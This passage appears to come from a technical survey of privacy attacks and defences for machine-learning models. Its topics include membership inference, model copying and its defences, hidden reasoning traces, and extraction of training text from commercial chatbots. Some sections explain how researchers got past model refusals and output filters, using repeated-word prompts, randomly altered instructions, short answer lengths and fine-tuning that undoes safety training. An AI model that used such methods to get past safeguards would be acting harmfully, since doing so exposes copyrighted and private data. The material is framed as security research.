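| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 1.1 billion | 91.9% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

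All five defences failed to protect the canaries. Data-free distillation looked safest in the usual test but was second worst in the stricter one. Its final model never trains on a private image, and some researchers had taken the artificial images' unfamiliar look as a sign of privacy.

DP-SGD did much better at similar accuracy. Earlier studies had compared their defences with versions of DP-SGD that were under 80% accurate because they were set to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Aerni and colleagues gave up the guarantee and tuned for accuracy, using newer training techniques. Their version had ε = 3,558, which makes the factor e<sup>ε</sup> more than 1,500 digits long, so the proof rules out practically nothing. Yet the attack found only 2.7% of the canaries, about a tenth as many as with HAMP.

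The proof's cautious assumptions may explain part of this gap, but Aerni and colleagues don't have a full theory of why DP-SGD works so well here. They also know of no attack designed for DP-SGD that beats LiRA in this setting, but a better attack could still change the ranking.

DP-SGD lost its advantage when pushed to its highest accuracy, 91.9%, where it exposed more canaries than SELENA did at 93.1%. Feldman's theory of the long tail suggests that a defended model may be unable to match an undefended model's accuracy without exposing some unusual examples.

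### Two ways to read the result

Aerni and colleagues conclude that developers should use DP-SGD even when they can't use a small ε. The same software can provide a strong guarantee for medical records and weaker, practical protection elsewhere, and in their tests DP-SGD took about as much computing power as the least demanding alternatives. *DIME* (2026) supports this conclusion with later experiments, which trained an image generator on 1,000 photographs of faces and tried five membership attacks. Without a defence, the attacks identified 10% to 22% of the photographs at a 1% false positive rate. With DP-SGD, they identified at most 1.8%, even at ε = 10, where the guarantee would allow an attacker to identify nearly all of them. These figures are averages, though, so a few photographs could still be exposed.

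Another reading is that the low-overhead defences had never been tested properly, and that a developer who tests them properly may find one that is good enough. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* points to evidence that ordinary measures against overfitting, especially when combined, can make membership attacks much less successful, as can starting from a pretrained model. It also argues that many developers avoid DP because it reduces accuracy and requires extra computation. But *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) found that examples unlike the rest of their class remain vulnerable even in models that don't overfit.

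For a small classifier trained on sensitive records, the evidence favours DP-SGD. The evidence is weaker for language models, because Aerni and colleagues tested only small photographs and private training can degrade a language model much more. A developer who mainly worries that a model will recite its training data can remove duplicates and leave some tokens out of the loss with little downside. Deduplication is also worth doing with DP, because repeated records weaken the privacy guarantee.

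Developers who rely on defences that need little computation also need a practical way to test them, and training 64 copies of a large language model takes too much computation. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes a way to identify the records most at risk using a single trained model. The paper presents the method as a first filter, so a developer would still have to attack those records to find out how exposed they are.

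## Experiments on defences against copying through queries

In theory, noisy answers, detection and query limits make copying a model harder but not impossible. To measure how much these defences help, researchers train one copy on a defended model's answers and another on undefended answers, then compare the two. They also check how much the defences worsen the service for honest users. Most of these experiments use small image classifiers, but several recent ones use language models.

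### Hiding the scores

An operator can return only the predicted label. Honest users get the same label as before, but they can't see whether the model was 51% or 99% confident.

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) copied neural networks that recognise digits and road signs. Hiding the scores and returning only labels had almost no effect on how often the copies agreed with the originals. Exact scores mattered more for the simple models that Tramèr and colleagues attacked by solving equations. Someone copying a neural network usually trains a new network on the answers, and labels are enough for that. But hiding the scores made the copies less useful for preparing other attacks, because inputs altered to fool a copy were less likely to fool the original.

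Scores matter more to an attacker who lacks relevant data. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) ran several published attacks on three classifiers. Some attackers sent images from other collections, such as general photographs to a digit classifier. Others had images of the right kind but no labels.

| Model | Original's accuracy | Copy from scores, other images | Copy from labels, other images | Copy from labels, relevant images |
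|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |
| House numbers | 96.2% | 92.5% | 87.6% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 95.6% | 87.8% | 78.1% | 91.7% |

When attackers used images from other collections, copies made from labels were 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than copies made from scores, although the two attacks also differed in other ways. Attackers who had relevant images more than made up for the missing scores. They needed only 8,000 queries, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 for the others, because they also trained their copies on images they never sent to the model. Hiding scores therefore works best against attackers who have little data of their own. Rounded scores still reveal the label, so rounding scores can't protect a model better than hiding them.

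### Noise that misleads the copy's training

In 2020, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed prediction poisoning, which alters the scores a model returns so that they push the copy's training in the wrong direction. The attacker trains the copy by bringing its scores closer to the returned ones. With the usual loss, the push on each class is the returned score minus the copy's current score. The table shows an invented example for one photograph.

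| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy's current scores | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Push from the true answer | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Altered answer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Push from the altered answer | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |

The altered answer still ranks "cat" first, so a user who only needs the label is unaffected. But training on it pushes the attacker's copy in exactly the opposite direction to the one the true answer would. The operator can't see the copy, so they have to estimate this effect using a stand-in model, which Dziedzic and colleagues say takes a lot of computation.

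*D-ADD* (2025), which proposes another defence, points out that an attacker can undo this kind of noise by keeping only the top label. In the example, the altered answer becomes (1, 0, 0) and the push becomes +0.50, −0.30 and −0.20, which is roughly the right direction again. So noise that never changes the top label protects no better than hiding the scores. The operator can also change some labels, but then honest users get wrong answers.

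Some defences limit that harm by giving misleading answers only to inputs that look unfamiliar. Dziedzic and colleagues object that these defences require the operator to have examples of attackers' inputs in advance, and that those inputs are hard to predict.

### Random answers near the boundary

Zheng and colleagues proposed the boundary differentially private layer in 2019 for models with two possible answers. It leaves most answers alone but randomises those for inputs within a chosen distance of the decision boundary, where many attackers concentrate their queries. The probability of reversing an answer in this zone is

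½ − ½ √((e<sup>ε</sup> − 1) / (e<sup>ε</sup> + 1)).

At ε = 0.01, this is about 46%, so the answers are close to coin tosses. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives 48% for the same ε. The formula limits what an attacker can learn by comparing two answers from the zone. If the attacker starts with even odds on whether the two true answers match, the odds after the comparison stay between e<sup>−ε</sup> and e<sup>ε</sup>.

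The boundary layer hides whether two queries to a finished model fall on the same side of the boundary. Despite its name, it doesn't protect training data as ordinary differential privacy (DP) does, by hiding whether one unit was in that data. The survey *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) notes that DP was not originally intended to prevent copying.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example approves debt-free applicants with incomes of at least £20,000 and randomises its decisions for incomes within £1,000 of that figure. It would refuse an applicant earning £20,500 about 46% of the time. If 5% of applicants fall in that zone, about 2.3% of all applicants would get the wrong decision. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* derives a theoretical trade-off in which the operator's accuracy and the attacker's fall at the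 same rate, and suggests that the layer may be a real example of it.

Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on logistic regressions and neural networks trained on data about mushrooms and adults' incomes. The defence worked well against attackers who sent few queries. But with many queries, the extraction rate in those tests came close to 90%, according to *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020).

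As with other defences that add random noise, the operator has to store answers and reuse them for repeated queries. Otherwise, an attacker could recover a single true answer with 95% confidence by sending the same query about 540 times. According to *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, later researchers built an attack that defeats the layer if it doesn't store answers.

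Storing answers doesn't hide the edges of the zone. An attacker could discover that the bank always refuses debt-free applicants below £19,000 and always approves them above £21,000, then guess that the threshold is halfway between. Even without guessing, the attacker would know the threshold to within 5%, which may be all that a competing lender needs.

### Detecting unnatural queries

PRADA, the detector Juuti and colleagues' paper is named after, looks for attackers who start with a few real inputs and generate variations of them. For each new query, it measures the distance to the nearest stored query from the same user that received the same label. The distances between an honest user's queries roughly follow a bell curve, but generated variations cluster at particular distances. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA uses a standard statistical test to check how well they fit a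 bell curve, and raises an alarm if the fit is too poor.

The table gives results for the digit classifier. The last column shows how many dummy queries an attacker who knows the detector would need to add to keep the distances looking normal.

| Attack | Queries before the alarm | Queries in the attack | Dummy queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for the boundary | 5,560 | 10,000 | 79,980 |
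| Small changes to real digits | 120 | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Larger changes towards random classes | 130 | 1,600 | 4,764 |

PRADA raised no false alarms for the simulated honest users of this model. But an attacker can still learn a lot before an early alarm. Juuti and colleagues designed the third attack, which started with 100 real digits. When PRADA raised the alarm, the attack's copy already agreed with the original on about 83% of test images, compared with 98% after 102,400 undetected queries.

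The road-sign classifier was harder to protect. With a cut-off that produced no false alarms, PRADA missed one of the four attacks. With a stricter cut-off, it detected that attack after 440 queries but also raised many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

Across both models, hiding an attack from PRADA took three to ten times as many dummy queries as the attack itself. Juuti and colleagues treat these figures as a minimum because they only calculated suitable distances for the dummy queries, and their simple attempts to create such queries failed. Attackers can evade PRADA more easily by spreading their queries over many accounts, since it analyses each user separately.

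An attacker can also avoid generated inputs. *D-ADD* found that PRADA failed to detect attacks that send ordinary photographs from another collection. An attacker with relevant images would be even harder to detect, because an honest customer might send the same images.

### Making suspicious users do computation

Dziedzic and colleagues keep every answer accurate but make users solve a puzzle to see it. The server sends a random string, and the user's computer must find an ending that gives the string a hash starting with *k* zeros, where a hash is a scrambled summary of fixed length. This takes about 2<sup>*k*</sup> attempts on average, but the server can check the result with one calculation.

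The puzzle's difficulty depends on how much the user seems to have learned. The operator trains 50 to 250 teacher models, as in PATE, and assigns each query a privacy loss that is higher when the teachers disagree. The system compares the user's total privacy loss with the total expected from an honest user after the same number of queries. At the researchers' setting, the target time for solving the puzzle doubles with every 93 units of difference.

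The table shows results for the CIFAR-10 model, whose own accuracy was 95.6%.

| User | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker with relevant images | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Attacker with images from another collection | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
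| Attacker with generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The puzzles made one attack about 170 times slower, but the attacker still got the same copy after a day. That delay may deter someone who wants to avoid paying for queries, but it would hardly stop a company that wants a valuable model. The most successful attacker waited only half a minute longer, because each of its queries required practically the same amount of puzzle-solving as an honest user's.

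Honest users with unusual inputs might face longer delays, because the system imposes long waits once small differences in cost add up. Images from another collection cost only about 17% more per query than the honest user's.

Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and chose queries with low privacy costs. This made the attackers' copies less accurate in most cases. An attacker with many accounts could keep the total for each account low. The researchers suggest charging for each query separately to counter this, but they didn't test it. The method would also be impractical for a large language model, because the operator would have to train dozens of additional models.

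### Reasoning traces that teach badly

A language model's answers contain much more information than a label. Reasoning traces are especially useful for training a student model, because they show the steps that lead to an answer. Operators who want to show the traces can try to alter them so that student models learn less from them.

Antidistillation sampling, a method from 2025, adjusts a language model's token choices as it writes, to make a student model trained on its output worse at a chosen task. The model normally picks each token at random according to a list of probabilities. The operator uses a small stand-in student to estimate how much training on each candidate token would harm a student's performance on the task. The method then multiplies each token's probability by e<sup>λh</sup>, where *h* is the estimated harm and λ is the strength of the defence, and rescales the probabilities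 to add up to 1.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, and only the second would harm a student, with *h* = 1. Setting λ = 1 raises the second token's probability to 64%. A higher λ protects more but makes the model choose less suitable tokens, which can make its answers worse. The protection depends on how closely the attacker's student resembles the stand-in.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) alters the trace after the model has written it. One version uses another language model to rewrite the trace so that it keeps its meaning and reaches the correct answer but is harder to learn from. The other uses a stand-in student to calculate which changes would most impair a student's learning. The paper reports that the first version worked better, greatly reducing what students learned while improving the original model's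 performance. The method can also add a watermark, which the researchers detected in student models without any false alarms.

These results come from the method's inventors, so outside tests would be valuable. They could check whether the protection still works if an attacker has another model rewrite the traces again before training on them. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attackers did something similar to other protected outputs.

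### Decoy knowledge

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, try to waste the attacker's queries. Their defence, Knowledge Trap, targets attackers whose software picks out concepts from earlier answers and asks about those the copy is least certain of. It works as follows:

1. The operator prepares 1,500 true but nearly useless facts, such as details of the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids. Each fact links to three others.
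2. The system gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted.
3. If the score passes a cut-off, the system adds a sentence to the answer that mentions one of the decoys.
4. If the attacker asks about the decoy, the answer mentions more decoys.

In the main test, the attacker sent 500 queries to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the answers. Dai and Dong then measured how often the copy agreed with GPT-4.1 on five sets of medical, financial and legal questions. They also compared Knowledge Trap with older defences.

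| Defence | Copy's average agreement | Accuracy lost by honest users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| PRADA | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| DRW, a watermark | 43.1% | 4.8% |
| Prediction poisoning | 42.6% | 2.1% |
| HoneypotNet, an earlier decoy method | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Knowledge Trap | 37.8% | 0.0% |

The older defences barely affected the copy. On one set of financial questions, prediction poisoning even raised the copy's agreement from 28.4% to 33.7%. The original method was designed to alter a classifier's scores, but the attacker here received only text, so this isn't a direct test of it. The watermark was also unlikely to prevent copying, because it is meant to prove copying after the fact.

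Knowledge Trap had a larger effect, but the copy still kept most of its agreement with the original. In a separate run of 200 medical queries, over 90% of those sent after detection went to decoys. With 1,000 queries, the defence reduced the copy's agreement on medical questions from 68.5% to 57.2%. The reduction shrank to 8.1 points with 2,000 queries, because the attacker had used up some of the decoys. A determined competitor could send far more queries, so the operator would need many more decoys.

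Dai and Dong also tested the defence against four adaptive attackers. Deleting the added sentences or asking another model to screen out obsolete topics helped the attacker very little. Discarding answers that seemed irrelevant backfired because it removed useful ones too. Rewriting the queries to look less suspicious raised the copy's agreement on medical questions from 54.1% to 56.7%, still below the 62.3% reached without a defence.

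A more careful attacker could probably do better. Under the published formula, a short query with none of the suspicious words scores at most 0.55, however long the session lasts. The cut-off is 0.6, so an attacker who sent only such queries would never trigger the decoys. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 delayed detection until the 115th query, and the copy performed no worse than one made without the defence.

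The claim that honest users lose nothing also needs more testing. None of 8,242 exam questions triggered the defence, but real customers may have long sessions. With the formula set for 500 queries, anyone sending questions of at least eight tokens would pass the cut-off after about 180 questions. The harm would be mild because the answers would stay correct and only gain an irrelevant sentence.

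Dai and Dong acknowledge that the trap may work less well against attackers who choose questions in other ways, such as at random. An attacker using a prepared list of questions has no reason to follow the decoys.

### What students learn from traces and summaries

OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces and shows users only summaries. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes an experiment on how much this reduces what a student model learns about cybersecurity. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, working on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on full traces and the other on the summaries. It then gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct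 answers.

OpenAI tested the students on SEC-bench Pro and on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in software. It also varied the reasoning budget, which limits how much a student can write while working on a problem. The largest budget was a weighted count of about 520,000 tokens.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Reasoning budget | Student from summaries | Student from full traces |
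|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before | Largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | Largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | Largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | Largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full traces worked better than training on summaries at the largest budget but worse at low ones, possibly because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and uses up a small budget before finishing. Someone who wants a cheap, fast copy might therefore lose little by training on summaries.

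Reinforcement learning also made up for much of what the summaries left out. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, above the 13.3% that the student trained on full traces scored without reinforcement learning. An attacker with enough computing power and problems whose answers a program can check may therefore not need the hidden traces. On ExploitBench, however, the gap between the students widened after reinforcement learning, from 6.4 to 9.8 points.

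OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of capabilities, including skills beyond the tasks in the traces. The results at the largest budget support this, but they come from one pair of student models, and OpenAI plans to test others, as well as other training methods. Because the company already hides its traces and has a commercial interest in doing so, independent replication would be useful.

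### Attacks on hidden reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning trace works only if users can't get the model to reveal it. OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse requests for its reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples. Separate classifiers check each request and each answer, including the data that the model sends to outside tools, where reasoning could leak. The system also ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone edits an earlier message.

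OpenAI tested these defences using six AI models as attackers. The attackers could see only what an outside user sees and could adapt their approach to the answers.

| Target of the attack | Success against GPT-6 Astra at its release | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

These are large improvements, and unlike many tests of defences, this one used attackers that adapt. But the systems compared had different models as well as different safeguards, so the test doesn't show how much each safeguard contributed. OpenAI designed and ran the test, and human attackers might find methods that the six models didn't.

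A low success rate can also be less reassuring when an attacker makes many attempts. If attempts were independent, about 20 out of 10,000 would succeed at a rate of 0.2%, and about 90 at 0.9%. Thousands would have succeeded at the old rates, and each failed attempt gives the operator another chance to close the account. The safeguards therefore depend partly on detecting attackers who use many accounts, which this test didn't measure.

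OpenAI also did not report how often the safeguards block legitimate requests. According to 日本時事新聞, they cause problems for the many applications that shorten long conversations by summarising old messages or trimming the results from tools, because the system now discards the reasoning that followed. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make its answers worse. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to a conversation, without changing earlier parts, and offers its own tool for shortening one without losing the reasoning.

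O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to read them when a model works on its own. Reasoning traces aren't always reliable, but they are often the first sign that something is going wrong, and seeing them may let a person stop the model before it does something destructive. Summaries can provide some warning, but only if they include the step that went wrong.

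## Training text recovered from deployed products

Outside researchers have recovered thousands of passages of training text from commercial chatbots, and in a few cases nearly a whole novel. They did so without knowing what the chatbots were trained on, and despite developers usually teaching them not to recite that material.

### ChatGPT in 2023

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. With ordinary prompts, only about 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to passages copied from the web, less than for any other model in the study. When the researchers asked it to repeat a single word endlessly, it often stopped after a few hundred repetitions and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. This prompt raised the rate of copying about 150-fold.

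"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" reports recovering over 10,000 different passages of training text from ChatGPT with $200 worth of queries. The longest passage had more than 4,000 characters. Of 15,000 outputs checked for personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses, 16.9% contained memorised ones.

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers combined four public datasets into nine terabytes of text and searched it for exact matches of at least 50 tokens with the model's outputs. To choose that length, they compared a large public dataset with news articles written after it was complete. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with the dataset, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe. The method misses any training text that isn't in the nine terabytes. When the researchers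 searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them on the web, but the automatic check had found only 70.

The study also tested how much protection comes from safety training, which teaches a model to behave as a helpful assistant and to refuse some requests. The researchers gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had already produced all of them under the attack. A related OpenAI model that wasn't designed for conversation completed 75%. Safety training had therefore made the chatbot much less likely to recite the passages, but they were still in its weights. A company that ran only this standard test on its finished chatbot could wrongly conclude that the model had memorised very little.

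Deduplication also looked less effective here than in experiments that compared models trained on original and cleaned data. Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, copied 0.55% of its output from the web when trained without deduplication and 0.60% when trained with it. Nasr and colleagues think the deduplication was too coarse.

The researchers told OpenAI about the attack in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. ChatGPT then began flagging such requests as a violation of its terms, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’*. This blocked one way of extracting the text but left the text in the model. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) used two attacks that undo safety training to recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models.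 *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes a set of experiments in which a researcher fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and got it to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles.

### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover entire books from four products in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent them randomly altered versions of the instruction until one worked. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it to continue, without supplying any more of the text. They limited the length of each answer, which helped them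 evade output filters.

The models often changed a few words, so the researchers needed a score that allowed for small differences but ignored chance matches. They calculated it as follows:

1. Find every stretch of words that appears in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join stretches separated by no more than two words, and discard any result shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining stretches if they are no more than ten words apart, and discard any result shorter than 100 words.
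4. Divide the number of matching words that remain by the length of the book.

For example, if a model reproduces 60 words, replaces the next five and then reproduces another 70, all 130 matching words count. If it reproduces only the first 60, none count. The score also excludes passages that appear in the wrong order, so it probably underestimates how much of a book the model produced.

The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the requests to continue.

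| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Altered instructions tried | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced over 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the tests, which covered 13 books, recovered 10% or less. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced was about 3,700 words.

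These results don't show which company's model memorised the most. The researchers adjusted the settings separately for each model, and different settings could greatly change how much of the same book Gemini produced. GPT-4.1's score was low, at 4.0%, partly because it refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again at the beginning of each chapter and retried after refusals.

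Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies in September 2025 and found 90 days later that the method still worked on some of the systems. By then, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat interface. All four companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

### A dispute over fine-tuned models

Several companies let customers fine-tune their models, which gives an attacker another way around safety training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books that weren't in the fine-tuning data, and generated 100 versions of each passage. They reported that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, even when fine-tuned only on novels by a different author,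 Haruki Murakami.

Cooper, who also co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, argues that this figure is invalid. It counts every run of at least five matching words, whereas researchers normally require about 37 words (50 tokens) to rule out chance. The summaries also give the model names, events and sometimes exact phrases. The figure excludes matches of five or more words that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still reassemble a sentence from shorter pieces. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51%, although the model never produced more than 20 consecutive words of the requested passage.

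In a version of the paper by Liu and colleagues, models fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors had an average coverage of 48.5%, but 76.6% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in matches of at least 50 words, or less than 3% of a typical book. But in GPT-4o's output, passages of at least 50 words made up 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of *The Hunger Games*, which chance can't plausibly explain.

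Liu and colleagues also compared books with text the models wrote from summaries of unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, so chance matches alone can't explain the 48.5%. But this comparison doesn't test whether a summary helps a model reconstruct the book it describes. Cooper recommends repeating the whole procedure on books published after the models' training ended, which the models can't have memorised.

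Cooper estimates that generating the text from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or around $140 per book. The attacker also needs a copy of the book to write the summaries and pick out the matching fragments. This makes the method a poor way to pirate a novel, but it can still reveal what a model has memorised.

An experiment on Llama 3.1, an open model with 405 billion parameters, supports the earlier finding about safety training. By the same five-word measure, the original model reproduced up to 92% of a book. The version trained as an assistant reproduced between 10.5% and 24.5%, but fine-tuning that version on Murakami's novels raised the figure to between 49.7% and 80.3%. An operator that lets users fine-tune its model can therefore lose some of this protection.

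### What extraction can and can't prove

Researchers recover famous texts most easily, and often choose them for that reason. Ahmed and colleagues mostly selected books that an open model was already known to have memorised. *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel, was the only book that none of the four products would begin to continue. Liu and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.70) between a book's number of ratings on the website Goodreads and their measure of how much the models had memorised. The results for Harry Potter are therefore weak evidence about whether an obscure novel could be recovered, and weaker evidence about a private letter.

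Attackers can sometimes extract text even if it appears in only one training document. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) recovered hundreds of such passages from GPT-2. The model may still have seen a passage more than once, because a single document can repeat the same text many times.

Because the training data is secret, researchers have to infer that a passage was in it. A long match between the passage and a model's output is strong evidence, especially if the same method fails on text published after training. Ahmed and colleagues tried their method on a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained, and it failed every time. Cooper and colleagues show that without such a comparison, a method can wrongly suggest memorisation. One published method searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a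 given sentence, and treats success as evidence of memorisation. It worked on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked on a remark a basketball player made long after the model's training ended.

Even a convincing match doesn't show where the developer got the text. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web pages for the longest passages they had recovered. When they ignored differences in capital letters and punctuation, they found all but about 13% of the passages over 150 words. An exact search missed about 90% of them, which on its own might suggest that the developers had trained on complete copies of the books.

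Checking outputs against public text misses leaks of private data. If ChatGPT had output a confidential medical letter, Nasr and colleagues wouldn't have detected the leak, because the letter wouldn't have been in their nine terabytes of public text. Outsiders can confirm that a secret has leaked only if they already know the secret, so these studies can't measure how often products reveal private records.

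Failing to extract a text doesn't prove that it was absent from the training data. Researchers already had a list of passages that GPT-Neo, an open model with six billion parameters, could complete from their openings. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from the model with unrelated prompts and recovered only about 35% of those passages.

### Differential privacy in Google's keyboard

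Differential privacy (DP) could provide an assurance of privacy that failed attacks can't, and at least one widely used product, Google's phone keyboard Gboard, relies on it. Gboard suggests the next word as people type. Google trains Gboard's language models with federated learning, in which each phone calculates an update from its owner's typing and sends a server that update instead of the text. The server combines updates from many phones to improve a shared model.

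Federated learning alone doesn't keep typed text private. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that someone who sees the update a phone sends to train Gboard's next-word model can recover the typed words with high accuracy, and often their order. Combining several examples in each update or adding noise on the phone didn't prevent this.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) that Google had trained and deployed more than twenty Gboard language models with DP, including all its next-word prediction neural networks. The unit of privacy is all the training data from one device, which for most people means all of their phone typing that Google trains on. This is much broader than VaultGemma's unit, a single sequence.

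Google can't control when phones are available, so it can't select them at random as the usual analysis of DP-SGD requires. It instead used DP-FTRL, a related method whose privacy guarantee doesn't depend on random selection. Like DP-SGD, it clips each phone's update and adds noise, but it coordinates the noise between rounds so that much of it cancels out over time. Google also started from models pretrained on public text.

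Xu and colleagues state the guarantee as a single number, ρ, from a version of DP called zero-concentrated DP. Their values range from 0.2 to 2, and smaller is stronger. A standard formula converts ρ to ε:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10<sup>-10</sup>, close to VaultGemma's value, ε is between about 4.5 and 15.6. The μ scale is more informative than ε, whose upper value looks like almost no protection. For the bell-curve noise used here, the range of ρ corresponds to a μ of about 0.6 to 2. Under the strongest guarantee, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the devices that weren't used in training could correctly identify at most about 4.5% of the devices that were. Under the weakest guarantee, that limit rises to about 37%.

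This guarantee covers what the finished model reveals, but it doesn't hide each phone's update from Google's server. To hide the updates, Google trained two of the models with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of many updates to the server. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) suggests that secure hardware could play a larger role in features that use generative AI.

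Google said in 2023 that all future neural language models for Gboard would need a differential privacy (DP) guarantee. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) describes Google's work on learning new words from users privately. Deployments outside the keyboard are harder to find. VaultGemma is a model for others to download and build on, and Sinha and colleagues named no live product in their 2026 talk on private fine-tuning. No company appears to have announced a general assistant trained entirely with DP.

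### Why a keyboard suits differential privacy

A keyboard model mainly needs to learn what many people type. If millions of users write "see you tomorrow", the model can learn the phrase without relying much on any single phone, so clipping and noise do little harm. A street address that only one person types is of little use to anyone else, so the model should not learn it. An assistant has to answer questions about obscure towns, rare diseases and little-used software, and the relevant facts may appear in only a few documents. DP limits how much a model can learn from any one person or document, which protects the address but also makes those facts hard to learn.

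The data also suits a privacy guarantee for each person, which is impractical for web text. Google can limit each phone's influence on the model without knowing who owns the phone or reading what they type.

A keyboard model must also be small enough to run on a phone, which reduces the total noise. With the same settings, a model with a thousandth of VaultGemma's parameters would have about 3% as much noise in each update. A keyboard's mistakes also matter less. If it doesn't suggest an unusual surname, the user can type the name in full, but someone who asks an assistant about a rare drug interaction may have no easy way to tell that the answer is wrong.

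## Copying campaigns against deployed models and the operators' response

In 2024, researchers used ordinary queries to recover one layer from each of two commercial OpenAI models. A model's answers are more useful to competitors than a single layer, and in 2026 several American AI companies reported that rivals were collecting millions of these answers to train their own models.

### One layer of OpenAI's models

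A language model's last step turns its hidden state, a list of *h* numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine how likely the model is to choose each token. The model calculates them by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state. Companies often keep *h*, the model's hidden width, secret because it gives a rough idea of the model's size.

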